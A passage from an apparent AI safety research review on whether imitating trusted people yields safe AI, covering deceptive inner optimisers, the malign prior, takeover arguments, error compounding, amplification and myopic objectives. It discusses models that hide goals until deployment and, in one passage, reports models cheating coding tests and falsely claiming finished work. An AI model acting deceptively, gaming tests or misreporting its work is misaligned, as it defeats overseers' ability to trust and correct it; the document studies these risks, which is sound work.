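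**Training would replace the optimiser with a constant.** Part of the deceptive network must predict what the human would do. During training, the inner optimiser's only important job is to approve that prediction every time. Cohen and Hutter argue that a bias towards simplicity should therefore replace the optimiser with a fixed "yes". Even without such a bias, its parameters would be more useful for improving the imitation, for example by spotting exceptions. They also argue that the optimiser couldn't protect itself. Withholding approval would raise the loss, so training would change it. Training would still adjust its parameters when it approves, and a part with only one workable choice can't steer a gradient that covers a huge number of parameters.

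The claim about the gradient is the weakest part of this objection. The gradient for each of the optimiser's parameters includes as a factor how much the strength of its approval changes when that parameter changes slightly. If the optimiser approves so firmly that small changes to a parameter make no difference, this factor is close to zero, so the gradient is too, and gradient descent would leave the parameter almost alone. Any weakening of the optimiser would have to come from something else, such as random noise, competition for the same parameters or weight decay, the common practice of shrinking every parameter slightly at each step. A commenter in the forum exchange made a related point, that training wouldn't change a deceptive optimiser's values because those values don't affect what it does in training.

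Lee and colleagues ran distillation experiments on suppressed knowledge. Training an existing model by imitation left its unused knowledge in place, but a student that started from random parameters didn't acquire such knowledge. The experiments didn't test hidden goals, but if goals behave the same way, imitation is unlikely to create a waiting optimiser in a student that starts from random parameters, and can't be relied on to remove one from an existing model.

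Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this objection isn't decisive, because it depends on the network's design. The inner optimiser might share parameters with the part that imitates people. They compare this to a network that names the subject of a picture and the artist of a song. If training continues on pictures alone, they expect the ability to name artists to fade as the shared parameters adapt to pictures, and a shared optimiser to fade in the same way. They also helped design the imitator that hands control back to its demonstrator. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* says this limits how much an inner optimiser could accomplish.

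An optimiser that does the imitating is a harder case for them. If the network predicts people by planning how best to predict them, its predictions depend on the planner, and a constant can't replace it. In the forum exchange where Kosoy discussed realizability, another participant distinguished this from a model that plans only because it imitates people who plan. He thought existing language models were clearly closer to the latter, since it is much easier to get them to plan by having them imitate a human planner than by setting up a case where predicting the planner requires solving a hard problem. Kosoy expected this to change once models could work out facts about human brains from the wider world, for example from how brains evolved, but she couldn't name a concrete milestone. Her theory implies that reasoning this sophisticated can't be fully separated from having goals. Even then,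 such an optimiser might aim only to get its current prediction right, in which case it would have no reason to wait for anything.

### Simulated planners and simulated worlds

In a 2023 post on Twitter, Yudkowsky observed that a system which can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning must contain that ability somewhere. The worry is that controlling people will turn out to be the best means to this subroutine's ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose an imitator has to predict how someone would manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments from a bank account. Its subroutine may find an excellent plan, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails and makes the payments. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the network contains the ability to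 plan, but not that anything in the network would use that ability to act on the real world. The imitator also does not need perfect planning to predict people, who plan rather lazily. This reply seems to answer the argument, but it is less reassuring when developers connect a model's outputs to a real email account, because the safety of what the model sends then depends on how closely its plans resemble a person's.

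Christiano's malign prior argument, from 2016, concerns a predictor that considers a vast range of programs as explanations of its data. Some of those programs simulate worlds in which intelligent beings evolve. The beings might guess that a predictor somewhere is running their world, output data that match what it has seen so far, and later slip in false predictions that serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would first have to pick our world from all the worlds worth influencing, then pick the right place in it to copy data from. A program that makes the same choices directly, without simulating any beings, produces the same data and is simpler. If leaving out the beings makes the program 100 bits shorter, it has about 10³⁰ times as much prior weight. Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will build, and he and Cohen have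 debated it without settling it. The argument also applies much less strongly to a trained network than to an ideal predictor, because a network with a fixed number of layers can't simulate the history of a world to make one prediction.

### Unable or unwilling?

Vasco Grilo (2024) posted a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, and several readers criticised its main argument. Matthew Barnett agreed that imitation learning is probably safe but thought the paper gave the wrong reason. He argued that no human has ever controlled all of humanity because no human has been able to, which doesn't show that nobody would choose to. We have no data on what people do with that much power. Barnett expected imitators to be safe because they wouldn't be very powerful, but he thought it unwise to rely on that in the long run.

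Grilo replied that most people wouldn't take large risks to turn $10 million into $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share this attitude. People also tend to gain power gradually, so an imitator that seized it suddenly would be acting unlike the people it imitates. Barnett accepted that extra wealth matters less to people the more they have. But he said he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without others' consent, provided they could get it and spend it.

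Barnett's point makes it much less reassuring that no human has ever taken over. A model that runs many copies of a person at high speed has opportunities the person never had, and the training data don't show how the person would use them. His point matters less for the claim that very few people would accept extinction, because that claim is about what people want. But the claim doesn't cover tyranny, and Cohen and Hutter argue only about extinction. Grilo agreed that tyranny would be a significant risk if a random person suddenly gained control of humanity.

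Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want most or all of humanity dead, and that someone could train a model to imitate them. Grilo answered that such groups couldn't afford the most powerful models, and put the cost of Google's Gemini at $630 million. The cost matters less if these groups can start from a model someone else has trained. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), base models, which have had only pretraining, are publicly available. Whoever writes the prompt for such a model strongly influences which kind of person it imitates.

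The prompt could also begin a story about an AI that takes over the world, as in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. Cohen and Hutter reply that the human author of such a story doesn't know how to take over the real world, and can only describe a plan that works in the story. This reply, like Barnett's reason for optimism, relies on the imitator's lack of ability. It also assumes the model knows no more about real takeovers than a human author, but Yudkowsky and janus both argued that a good predictor of text could exceed any single writer.

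### Models trained by imitation alone

Base models are the closest thing we have to powerful pure imitators of people. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes their behaviour as erratic and mentions a comparison with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who tries to sound convincing without caring what is true. *From Tokens To Agents* says that they treat an instruction as text to continue rather than a request, and that they reproduce whatever patterns are in their data, including misinformation and abuse.

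These faults look more like indiscriminate imitation than the plans of a hidden optimiser, which is slight evidence for Cohen and Hutter's view. But a deceptive imitator would also look like an ordinary one until it had something to gain, and their argument concerns models far more capable than these.

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a model before they release it to the public as an assistant. To keep it from drifting too far from the imitator it started as, they may add a penalty based on the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this can fail when the penalty is measured against a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person instead of the person. Suppose the person would take some harmful action with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but the imitator, being uncertain about the person,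 gives it a probability of one in a million. A model that always takes the action would incur a penalty of 69 nats measured against the person, but only 13.8 nats measured against the imitator, and a large enough reward would outweigh the smaller penalty. The imitator's error is harmless on its own because the imitator would almost never take the action, but it can become dangerous when a reward gives another model a reason to exploit it.

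The same problem arises if developers add a way of learning that pure imitation lacks. In a forum discussion of a safety plan that relied on Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, one critic imagined training an agent to copy Pac-Man players who are kind to the ghosts, then letting it improve by trying to raise its score. The agent would soon stop being kind. The person who proposed the plan replied that he wanted a model that learns as people do, and only by imitating them more faithfully over longer periods. No such method exists yet, and the critic doubted that one could.

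### Exactness, simplicity or neither

| Premise | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| An imitator of people learns some form of planning (Krueger) | Simplicity, and how much the task needs planning |
| The copied planner loses human limits (Krueger) | Simplicity, plus a lack of data that show the limits |
| An imitator that took over would be a very poor imitation, so it is unlikely (Cohen and Hutter) | Near-exactness, including in situations that no person has faced |
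| One account of human planning covers the whole dataset (Cohen and Hutter) | Simplicity |
| An inner optimiser connects its outputs to a lasting world (Hubinger and colleagues) | Neither; it depends on what is useful for the task |
| Training replaces an idle optimiser with a constant (Cohen and Hutter) | Mostly simplicity |
| A simulated plan becomes a real one (rational subroutine) | Neither; it depends on what the outputs control |
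| Simulated beings are a likely source of the data (malign prior) | Simplicity |
| The person would be safe with the imitator's opportunities | Neither |

A strong bias towards simplicity doesn't consistently favour either side, because it tends to remove whatever isn't needed to fit the training data. It may remove a limit on human planning that never appears in the data, as Krueger fears. But it also removes an inner optimiser if all the optimiser ever does in training is approve. Someone who expects a strong bias should therefore worry more about missing limits and less about schemers that stay idle during training. Someone who thinks the result depends heavily on the path that training takes has less reason to trust either prediction.

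## How much of the safety argument survives an inexact copy?

According to the three-line argument for imitation, an exact copy of a trusted person is as safe as the person. Cohen and Hutter require only a copy good enough that taking over the world would be a glaring error in the imitation. Real imitators are inexact. In his 2018 critique of Christiano's amplification scheme, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't know how fast the assurance of safety would fade as the copy became less exact, and that this depends on the sense in which the copy is close to the original.

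### Three ways to be nearly right

Yudkowsky thought we would have a pretty good guarantee if we knew for certain that a copy behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. A slightly duller Christiano might write a slower program for solving a Rubik's Cube, but he wouldn't hide a phone transmitter in it, as in the X-and-only-X problem.

It is hard to know that the error takes this form. Training with a bias towards simplicity tends to leave out what the examples don't show, like the exception at 1,001, rather than make the network a little worse than its demonstrator at everything. The missing part could be a scruple the demonstrator rarely acts on, instead of a little cleverness. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, also expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. In their example, an AI agent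 testing another model for scheming names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals that it is a test.

Yudkowsky expected the guarantee to disappear quickly if the copy's outputs are only numerically close to the person's, at least when something clever chooses the differences. Adding a 50-character transmitter to a 10,000-character program changes it by only 0.5%. Comparing probabilities instead doesn't help much. If a copy gives the person's answers 99.9% of the time and a program with a transmitter the other 0.1%, the KL divergence between the person and the copy is just 0.001. But someone who asks the copy for 5,000 programs will almost certainly get at least one with a transmitter.

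A copy could also pass a Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from the person. Yudkowsky thought that passing doesn't rule out harms that a human can't detect. For example, a judge who watches the cube solver work won't notice the radio signals.

Comparing the copy with the real person can expose small differences, but only slowly. Yudkowsky imagined a predictor that moves one millionth of its probability from the person's real messages to harmful ones. Each real message then favours an honest predictor by a factor of only about 1.000001, so it takes about seven million messages to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. At one day of human thought per message, that is about 19,000 years of work. He doubled the figure to allow for a million candidate predictors, some of which could get ahead through risky predictions that happened to be right. Christiano's best guess was that better mathematics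 could reduce the number needed to a fixed number of messages per bad predictor.

### Too hard or too loose

Yudkowsky thought that only a superintelligence could learn an exact copy. Developers could use a weaker system if they accepted a looser copy, but he thought they would have to loosen it a great deal before the task stopped being enormous. By then, the thing they were copying might not be very intelligent, or human, or known to be safe.

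He also set out what would change his mind. Let D be the imperfection that a scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person within that limit, and a DD-imitation is a similarly imperfect copy of a system built from D-imitations. Yudkowsky would take a practical interest in amplification if he believed all of the following:

1. Developers can build systems able to learn both kinds of copy before some other, unsafe AI ends the world.
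2. Both kinds reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate, despite the imperfections.
3. Enough copies working together can do something that decisively improves the world's prospects, and their goodness carries over to the whole.
4. Developers can trust one system to do the imitating, or can get faithful copies out of many systems they don't trust, at a bearable cost.

Yudkowsky had in mind a slowdown of about 20 times, but Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the scheme.

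The gap between fitting the data and matching the function most directly affects the condition about goodness. A D-imitation can lose a restraint that never came up in the examples. When developers then train a DD-imitation, its demonstrator already lacks the restraint, so the training loss rewards the new model for reproducing the fault.

### Christiano's substitutes for exactness

Christiano, who didn't rely on perfect imitation, proposed two safeguards that would work on imperfect copies.

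In one approach, which Christiano called informed oversight, a system more capable than the imitator checks the imitator's actions and gets some insight into the computation behind them. That insight could come from the imitator sharing parameters with a system that explains its actions. An overseer that understands why a cube solver writes to memory in a strange pattern doesn't need a separate test for radio signals. Christiano hoped amplification would provide the overseer, since a person who can consult many copies of a model should be more capable than one copy.

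The other safeguard is to check that the imitator is reliable even in the worst case. Developers would search for situations in which it is especially likely to do harm, prove that it won't do any, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. In the summation example, a developer who tests the copy on random numbers will probably miss the exception, but one who inspects it can see that it has no check for multiples of 1,001.

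With these safeguards, Christiano was content for imitators to "mess up all over the place" as long as none of them carried out harmful optimisation, such as searching for ways to achieve a goal nobody had chosen, because a less capable copy would then be less useful but no less safe.

The original argument only required the copy's outputs to match the person's. Christiano's version allows many wrong outputs but requires something to be true of the copy's process, and agreement on the examples can't establish that. He said that if someone convinced him that either safeguard was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

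Yudkowsky argued in his critique that a system able to imitate even people with an IQ of 90 for a day would be clever enough to hide things from its developers, unless they had a way to get faithful imitations from systems they couldn't trust. Errors could also pass from one round to the next. If a model has a blind spot, an overseer who consults copies of it to oversee its successor may share that blind spot.

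### Errors over a long task

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of steps an imitator gets wrong can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the demonstrator would reach. After one mistake, it may be in an unfamiliar situation and get every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most εT².

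If the imitator has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step (ε) and no mistake can be undone, a 100-step task has 0.5 bad steps on average and a 1,000-step task has 48. The longer task has ten times as many steps but nearly 100 times as many bad ones. If the imitator recovered immediately from every mistake, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the demonstrator act at first and hand over to the imitator gradually over several rounds of training. This gave better guarantees and produced better imitations of a person playing a racing game and of a planning program playing Mario Bros.

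Foster and colleagues later found that quadratic growth isn't inevitable. The older analysis used a loss that counts wrong steps. The logarithmic loss, which developers already use to train language models, instead rewards a model for making whole demonstrations probable. Suppose that the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that the model class contains its true function. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

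shortfall ≤ 8R log(2N/δ)/n.

The shortfall is how much less reward the imitator earns on average than the demonstrator. R is the most reward that anyone can earn over the whole task, N is the number of candidate models, and n is the number of demonstrations. Task length appears only through R, provided the model uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do.

The proof compares the imitator and the demonstrator up to their first disagreement. Until then, both have been in the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. We can therefore measure how often the imitator will go wrong in use from the demonstrator's own runs, but not what it will do afterwards.

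With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and a δ of 1%, the imitator loses at most about 1.5% of R. If only the final result counts, R stays the same for a task of any length. If every step is worth one point, the imitator loses at most 1.5 points over 100 steps and 15 over 1,000, so this maximum loss grows only in proportion to length. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make imitation worse. Their results for small language models were similar but less clear-cut.

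This is a large improvement, but less of it carries over to imitating people for safety. Because people vary in their choices, a task ten times as long may need 100 times as many demonstrations to keep the total shortfall below a fixed number of points. Realizability also fails for a person, so errors can again grow with task length, as Rohatgi and colleagues found, even if the imitator consults the demonstrator during training. For a simplified language model with two possible tokens, they give an efficient algorithm that reduces this growth by any chosen constant factor, though a larger factor takes more computation. The bound also covers only average reward, so a 1.5% shortfall could mean slightly worse work every time or a complete disaster in 1.5% of runs.

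Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, like the force that a robot applies at each joint. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems in which the effects of a small disturbance die away. They assumed a demonstrator whose actions change smoothly with the situation and involve no chance. Even so, they proved that on some tasks, any imitator that is equally smooth and free of chance makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the demonstrator's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. At a growth rate of 10% per step, for example, an error of a tenth of a millimetre reaches 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

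The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator who keeps it steady. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in, and the right corrections for one make the other unstable. A robot that did nothing would remain steady, but it would be a poor imitator. In the simulations, doing nothing or acting at random eventually worked better than any learned imitator.

Simchowitz and colleagues found that robots do better when they commit to several actions at a time, and that the problem also shrinks when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, because a better learning procedure alone cannot solve the problem. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially.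 Language models output discrete tokens, so the milder results are the relevant ones for a model that answers questions in text.

### Errors in a tree of copies

HCH divides its work among many people who each do a short task, which limits how far any one of them can drift. But it also makes far more calls to the model. If a tree makes 1,000 calls and each fails independently with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

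Voting sharply reduces the chance of error. If the tree makes every call three times and takes the majority answer, a wrong answer requires at least two failures, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. Over the whole tree, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 0.3%, while the computation triples.

Even that may not be low enough, because imitative amplification repeats the process. If one wrong answer ruins the tree, the next model learns from a tree that fails 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the previous model. With the same tree and the same voting, the failure rate rises to 2.6% in the next round and 87% in the one after. If the first model instead fails once in 10,000 calls, the rate falls to 0.003% and then to 0.0003%. The rate falls from round to round only if it starts below about one failure in 3,000 calls.

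Christiano described this trade-off in general terms in 2016. A tree multiplies a small failure rate by a constant, while voting roughly squares it, so combining them lowers the rate if it starts low enough. He added that mistakes by the human and by the training method limit how reliable the result can become.

He also explained why voting is harder here than in ordinary computing, where there is one correct result. His plan was for three copies to talk, propose an action each and then vote on which proposals to approve. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise one another's as good, voting can't bring the chance of a bad answer below 1%. With long plans, three sound copies may each have a different one, and choosing one means depending on the copy that understands it. A faulty copy that is much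 cleverer than the other two might also persuade them.

The arithmetic depends most on the assumption that the copies fail independently, which is hard to defend for copies of a single model. If all the failures come from questions that every copy gets wrong, voting changes nothing and the tree still fails 63% of the time. If only a tenth of the failures come from such questions, the tree fails about 10% of the time, instead of the 0.3% expected under independence. Voting can even increase errors. On a question that each copy independently gets wrong 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97% of the time.

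Simplicity bias makes shared errors likely. A model that missed the exception at 1,001 gives the same wrong answer every time we ask. Separately trained models can correct one another if their errors come from chance differences between training runs, like those Hubinger cited for BERT, but not if the same gap in the data led them all to the same simple function.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents doing safety research are likely to make more closely correlated errors than human researchers, because the agents share parameters, data and training. Suppose that five safety checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases, but if they all rest on the same false assumption, they could all miss it once in ten. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can therefore be badly wrong even when no individual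 result is.

They also cite developers' figures that make a uniform failure rate look unrealistic. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so these figures don't measure how well imitation works. But they suggest that a model with a low average failure rate can fail very often on the hardest questions, which people would most want a tree to answer.

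### A model that aims only at its next action

By 2021, Hubinger agreed that plain imitation is not enough. He considered it unsafe to amplify a model trained to imitate a trusted person, Bob, if developers know only that it seems to behave like him. He thought even training such a model was probably unsafe, because the developers might well end up with an inner optimiser that has some other objective and happens to behave similarly. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), he argued instead for a model with a specific objective. His main example was a model that aims to produce the action closest to what HCH would do.

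Such a model could be a powerful optimiser, deciding how to use its computing time and working out HCH's answer by whatever methods it found best, which need not resemble a tree of people. But it would be myopic, meaning that its objective would cover only its own next action, not that action's consequences. If HCH would answer a question with a 50-year plan for a city's water supply, the model would have to reason about those 50 years to write the same plan, but its objective would be only to match the answer. It would therefore have no reason to deceive anyone now in order to bring about something later.

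If developers could build this model, inexactness would be much less dangerous. The model's errors would come from limited ability, as with the duller Christiano, and it would use what ability it had to reduce them.

Yudkowsky doubted that a myopic system could do the work people wanted from it. His example was designing a tiny machine whose effects on the world unfold over hours and days. A computer can do far-sighted work even though its transistors have no model of the future, and he thought the same would hold for a system whose parts were the people in HCH. He endorsed a commenter's restatement of his principle, which was that if a system's plans succeed in having specific far-reaching effects, the system must have reasoned about far-reaching effects.

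Hubinger agreed that a capable imitator of HCH would need to fully understand long-term planning. He also agreed that such a model might well acquire long-term aims of its own by default, but he denied that it had to.

A commenter called dxu, arguing as Yudkowsky might, said that a model that copies HCH thoroughly is no safer than HCH, while one that doesn't probably loses the planning that made HCH worth copying. On this view, deception comes from the same reasoning that makes a planner effective, so no simple restriction can remove the deception and keep the effective planning. Hubinger replied that developers should choose something to imitate that wouldn't deceive them. HCH is far too slow to run directly, so they need a model that imitates it, and myopia is meant to stop that model from adding deception that HCH lacks.

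This answer relies heavily on HCH. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, expected Yudkowsky to object that the long-term planning had just moved into HCH, which would then be dangerous or, more realistically, not capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was probably safe but too weak. He suggested giving a myopic model a stronger objective, such as finding the hypothesis that scores highest when HCH's estimate of its prior probability is multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

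Edouard Harris thought Yudkowsky's main objection was that we have no Bob trustworthy enough to copy. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was the copying itself. He said that accurate copies able to do the work of an army of Bobs would arrive many years too late, and that inaccurate ones would kill everyone if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Hubinger considered this a legitimate objection to straightforward imitative amplification but not to his own proposal.

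Hubinger's proposal needs a myopic objective that is simple enough for training to find. He pointed to a decision theory called LCDT as proof that one exists. An LCDT agent assumes that its actions can't affect other agents, so it sees nothing to gain by deceiving them. Hubinger conceded that LCDT was more complicated than he would like, because it needs a definition of "agent". A commenter thought that LCDT removes the motive for deception but leaves the model too broken to use, because the model has to simulate people in order to simulate HCH, and it would reason badly about how its choices affect them.

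Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it already has to plan as HCH does. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably produce the wrong objective, but said that other steps in his plan would deal with this. So for both Hubinger and Yudkowsky, a low imitation loss isn't enough to show that a model is safe, because a deceptively aligned model could also have a low loss.

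### What each proposal has to copy

Some plans for making advanced AI safe don't need an exact copy. Bowkis and colleagues outline one in which each generation of AI agents helps human researchers to assess the next. It is not a developer's published safety case. An early assessment might combine many experiments in which the new model behaves well with evidence from inside the network. The plan doesn't require the model to match a person on every input, but researchers still have to infer from data what function the model has learned, because they have to judge what good behaviour in tests implies about situations too dangerous to try.

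| Proposal | What the model must copy | What fails if it only fits the examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate a trusted person | The person's function on every input met in use | Trust in the person gives no assurance on inputs the examples didn't cover |
| Imitative amplification | In every round, the function of a human who consults the model | Errors spread through the tree and into later rounds, and voting doesn't remove shared ones |
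| Amplification with Christiano's safeguards | No exact function, but its process must be free of harmful optimisation | Safety depends entirely on whether oversight and worst-case checks find the faults |
| Myopic imitator of HCH | HCH's next action, which must also be the model's own objective | The model may have another objective and depart from HCH after training |
| Imitator that hands control back | The demonstrator's function, which must be among the models it keeps | If the true model is missing, the others may agree on a harmful action, so no handover happens |
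| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving an imitator | The person's very low probabilities for harmful actions | Reward can favour a harmful action to which the imitator gives too high a probability |
| Safety research by AI agents | No person exactly, but the agents' research must be sound | Reviewers may miss unfamiliar errors, and several checks may share one flaw |

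## Can training be made to copy the process itself?

Ordinary imitation learning shows a model what the demonstrator did but not how. To help the model copy the process, developers could record the demonstrator's intermediate steps, train the model's internal states to have the same effects as the demonstrator's, or start the model from the same weights as the demonstrator. They could also replace the network's bias towards simplicity with human judgement about which explanations of the data are plausible. Some of these methods need things that a human demonstrator can't supply.

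### Recording the steps

Many datasets for imitation learning come from a search program or a script, and developers usually throw its intermediate results away. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, proposed keeping them. Their method, procedure cloning, trains a model to predict the demonstrator's steps and then its action. If z₁ to z_L are the recorded steps for input x, and a is the action, the loss is

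L = average of [−log q(a | x, z₁, …, z_L) − Σₗ log q(zₗ | x, z₁, …, zₗ₋₁)].

Without the steps, this is the loss for behavioural cloning. In use, the model receives only x and generates the steps itself.

In one experiment, the demonstrator found its way through mazes by breadth-first search, which explores outwards until it reaches the goal and then traces the route back. Yang and colleagues saved a snapshot of the search after each expansion and trained a network to turn each snapshot into the next. In a new maze, they ran the network repeatedly until the traced route reached the agent's square, then read off the move. The network can be run more times for a longer search, so its fixed number of layers doesn't limit the search's length.

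Procedure cloning achieved 100% accuracy on unseen mazes. In the larger mazes (32 by 32 squares), behavioural cloning reached the goal in nearly all its training mazes but never in a new one. Another network learned to predict the snapshots as a side task but didn't use them to choose its move. The side task helped only in the smaller mazes, so procedure cloning's benefit seems to come from making the action depend on the steps.

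Yang and colleagues note that predicting the steps takes extra computation and someone has to decide what to record. For a set of simple video games, they kept only the best sequence of moves the search found and the position it led to, so the model never saw most of the search. A human demonstrator would have to describe the steps. *Thought Cloning* (2023) suggests learning from people who think aloud while they act, but its experiments used only synthetic thoughts in a simulated world.

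Recorded steps would only partly solve the problem with the summation program. For n = 4, the record might read "not a multiple of 1,001; 1; 3; 6; 10". A model that imitates this has to give every running total, so it can't use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to skip to the final sum. But it could compute each total with the formula instead of adding to the previous one, since the record doesn't show how the program got from 6 to 10. The record does show that the program checks for multiples of 1,001, but the check gives the same result for every n up to 1,000, so a model can match all the records by always writing "not a multiple of 1,001". Even a model that did the check properly would have no example of what the program does when n is a multiple.

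### Wrong steps that work as well

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of the steps matters. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 squares, using examples from A*, a search algorithm that keeps a list of squares to explore. A* always picks the square with the lowest sum of the moves taken to reach it and its distance from the goal, ignoring walls. It prints a line whenever it adds a square to the list or finishes exploring one, and the transformers learned to write these lines before giving the path.

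These records have an exact meaning, so the researchers could write a program to check them. It replays a record and rejects it if, for example, a line explores a wall or the record leads to a different path from the one the model gives. The researchers also made a second training set, in which each maze had its correct path but the search record of another maze. Each model in this table took its test on new mazes of the kind it had trained on:

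| Mazes | Search records in training | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 0% |
| May have loops | From the same maze | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| May have loops | From another maze | 89.1% | 0% |

Models did much better when they wrote a record before the path, but training on records of the wrong maze helped at least as much as training on records of the right one. On cave-like mazes, which neither model had seen, the model trained on swapped records found 95.4% of paths and the one trained on correct records found 62.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths widened the gap between how often the answers were correct and how often the steps were valid. For the model trained on correct records of mazes with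 loops, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that had a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The researchers also tried swapping only some of the records. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped records grew. They concluded that the records need to be consistent but don't need to be correct. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) repeats this view. A record of another maze contains no information about the current one, so the network must find the path some other way. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that makes the problem easier for the model, regardless of what the text means to a reader.

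This is strong evidence that better answers don't show that a model has adopted the demonstrator's procedure. It is weaker evidence about the models trained on correct records, which might still use those records. The check is also strict, because a single bad line invalidates a record. A model that gets each line right 99.9% of the time would write a faultless 500-line record only 61% of the time. But length doesn't seem to explain all the errors. In a separate test, 87.9% of correct paths had valid records on mazes as hard as those in training, and 51.8% did on the hardest mazes, where A*'s own records were about twice as long. At the same error rate per line, I'd expect about 78% on the hardest mazes.

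A difference in access to the original maze may explain the two maze studies' results. Yang and colleagues' network chose its move from the last snapshot alone, so the snapshots had to contain the answer. A transformer still has access to the original maze when it writes the path, so it can produce the path without using the record. One could test whether it does by changing a line in the record and checking whether the path changes to match.

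### Training on changes to internal states

Interchange intervention training applies this kind of test inside a network and makes it part of the loss. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) start from a program and choose which of the network's units should correspond to each of the program's variables. They run the program on one input with one variable set to the value it would have on another input. They then make the corresponding swap in the network and train it to give the program's output.

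Their smallest example is a network that computes "A and B", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B and h₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B,

and answers true if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. If both inputs are true, the total is 1.05. Otherwise it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right.

The program stores A in one variable and B in another, then checks whether both are true. Suppose A is false and B is true, but we replace the first variable with its value from an input where A is true and B is false. The program now has two true values and answers true. In the network, the same replacement changes h₁ to 0.45 and leaves h₂ at 0.5, so the total is 0.95 and the network answers false. To answer true, it needs the small contribution that each unit gets from the other input, which the program doesn't use.

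There are 32 possible swaps, counting both variables and all pairs of inputs, and the network agreed with the program on 26 of them. One training step on the swap just described raised the main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly changed the output layer. The network then agreed with the program on all 32 swaps. Its answers to ordinary inputs did not change, so no test of those answers could have detected the difference.

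Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss on these swaps is zero, the program correctly describes how the network responds to them. They also tried the method on larger networks. In one task, the network receives four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determines which of the other three it should output. The training examples left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right. Ordinary training gave 99.1% accuracy on the training examples and 0% on the test. Interchange training gave 93.9% on the test, but only when it included swaps between positions, such as putting the network's representation of a 2 from the bottom left into the top right. Without those swaps, it gave 0.09%. Swapping parts of the images instead gave 90.9%, so much of the improvement probably came from exposing the network to the missing combinations.

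The evidence for interchange training itself is clearer in a language task, where the network had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With extra training examples, the network answered perfectly but scored very low on internal swaps. Interchange training brought both scores close to 100%. The two networks therefore gave nearly the same answers, but only the one given interchange training had the program's internal structure.

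The method needs someone to supply the program and say which units should represent which variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different choices of units can give different results. If the demonstrator is a program or another network, developers can change its internal states and record what happens, but they can't do this with a person. If someone is adding 36 and 59, nobody can replace the 1 she is carrying with the 0 from a different sum and see what she writes. Psychologists could write a program that describes how people add and use that as the target, but the network would then copy their theory, including its mistakes.

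### Starting from the same weights

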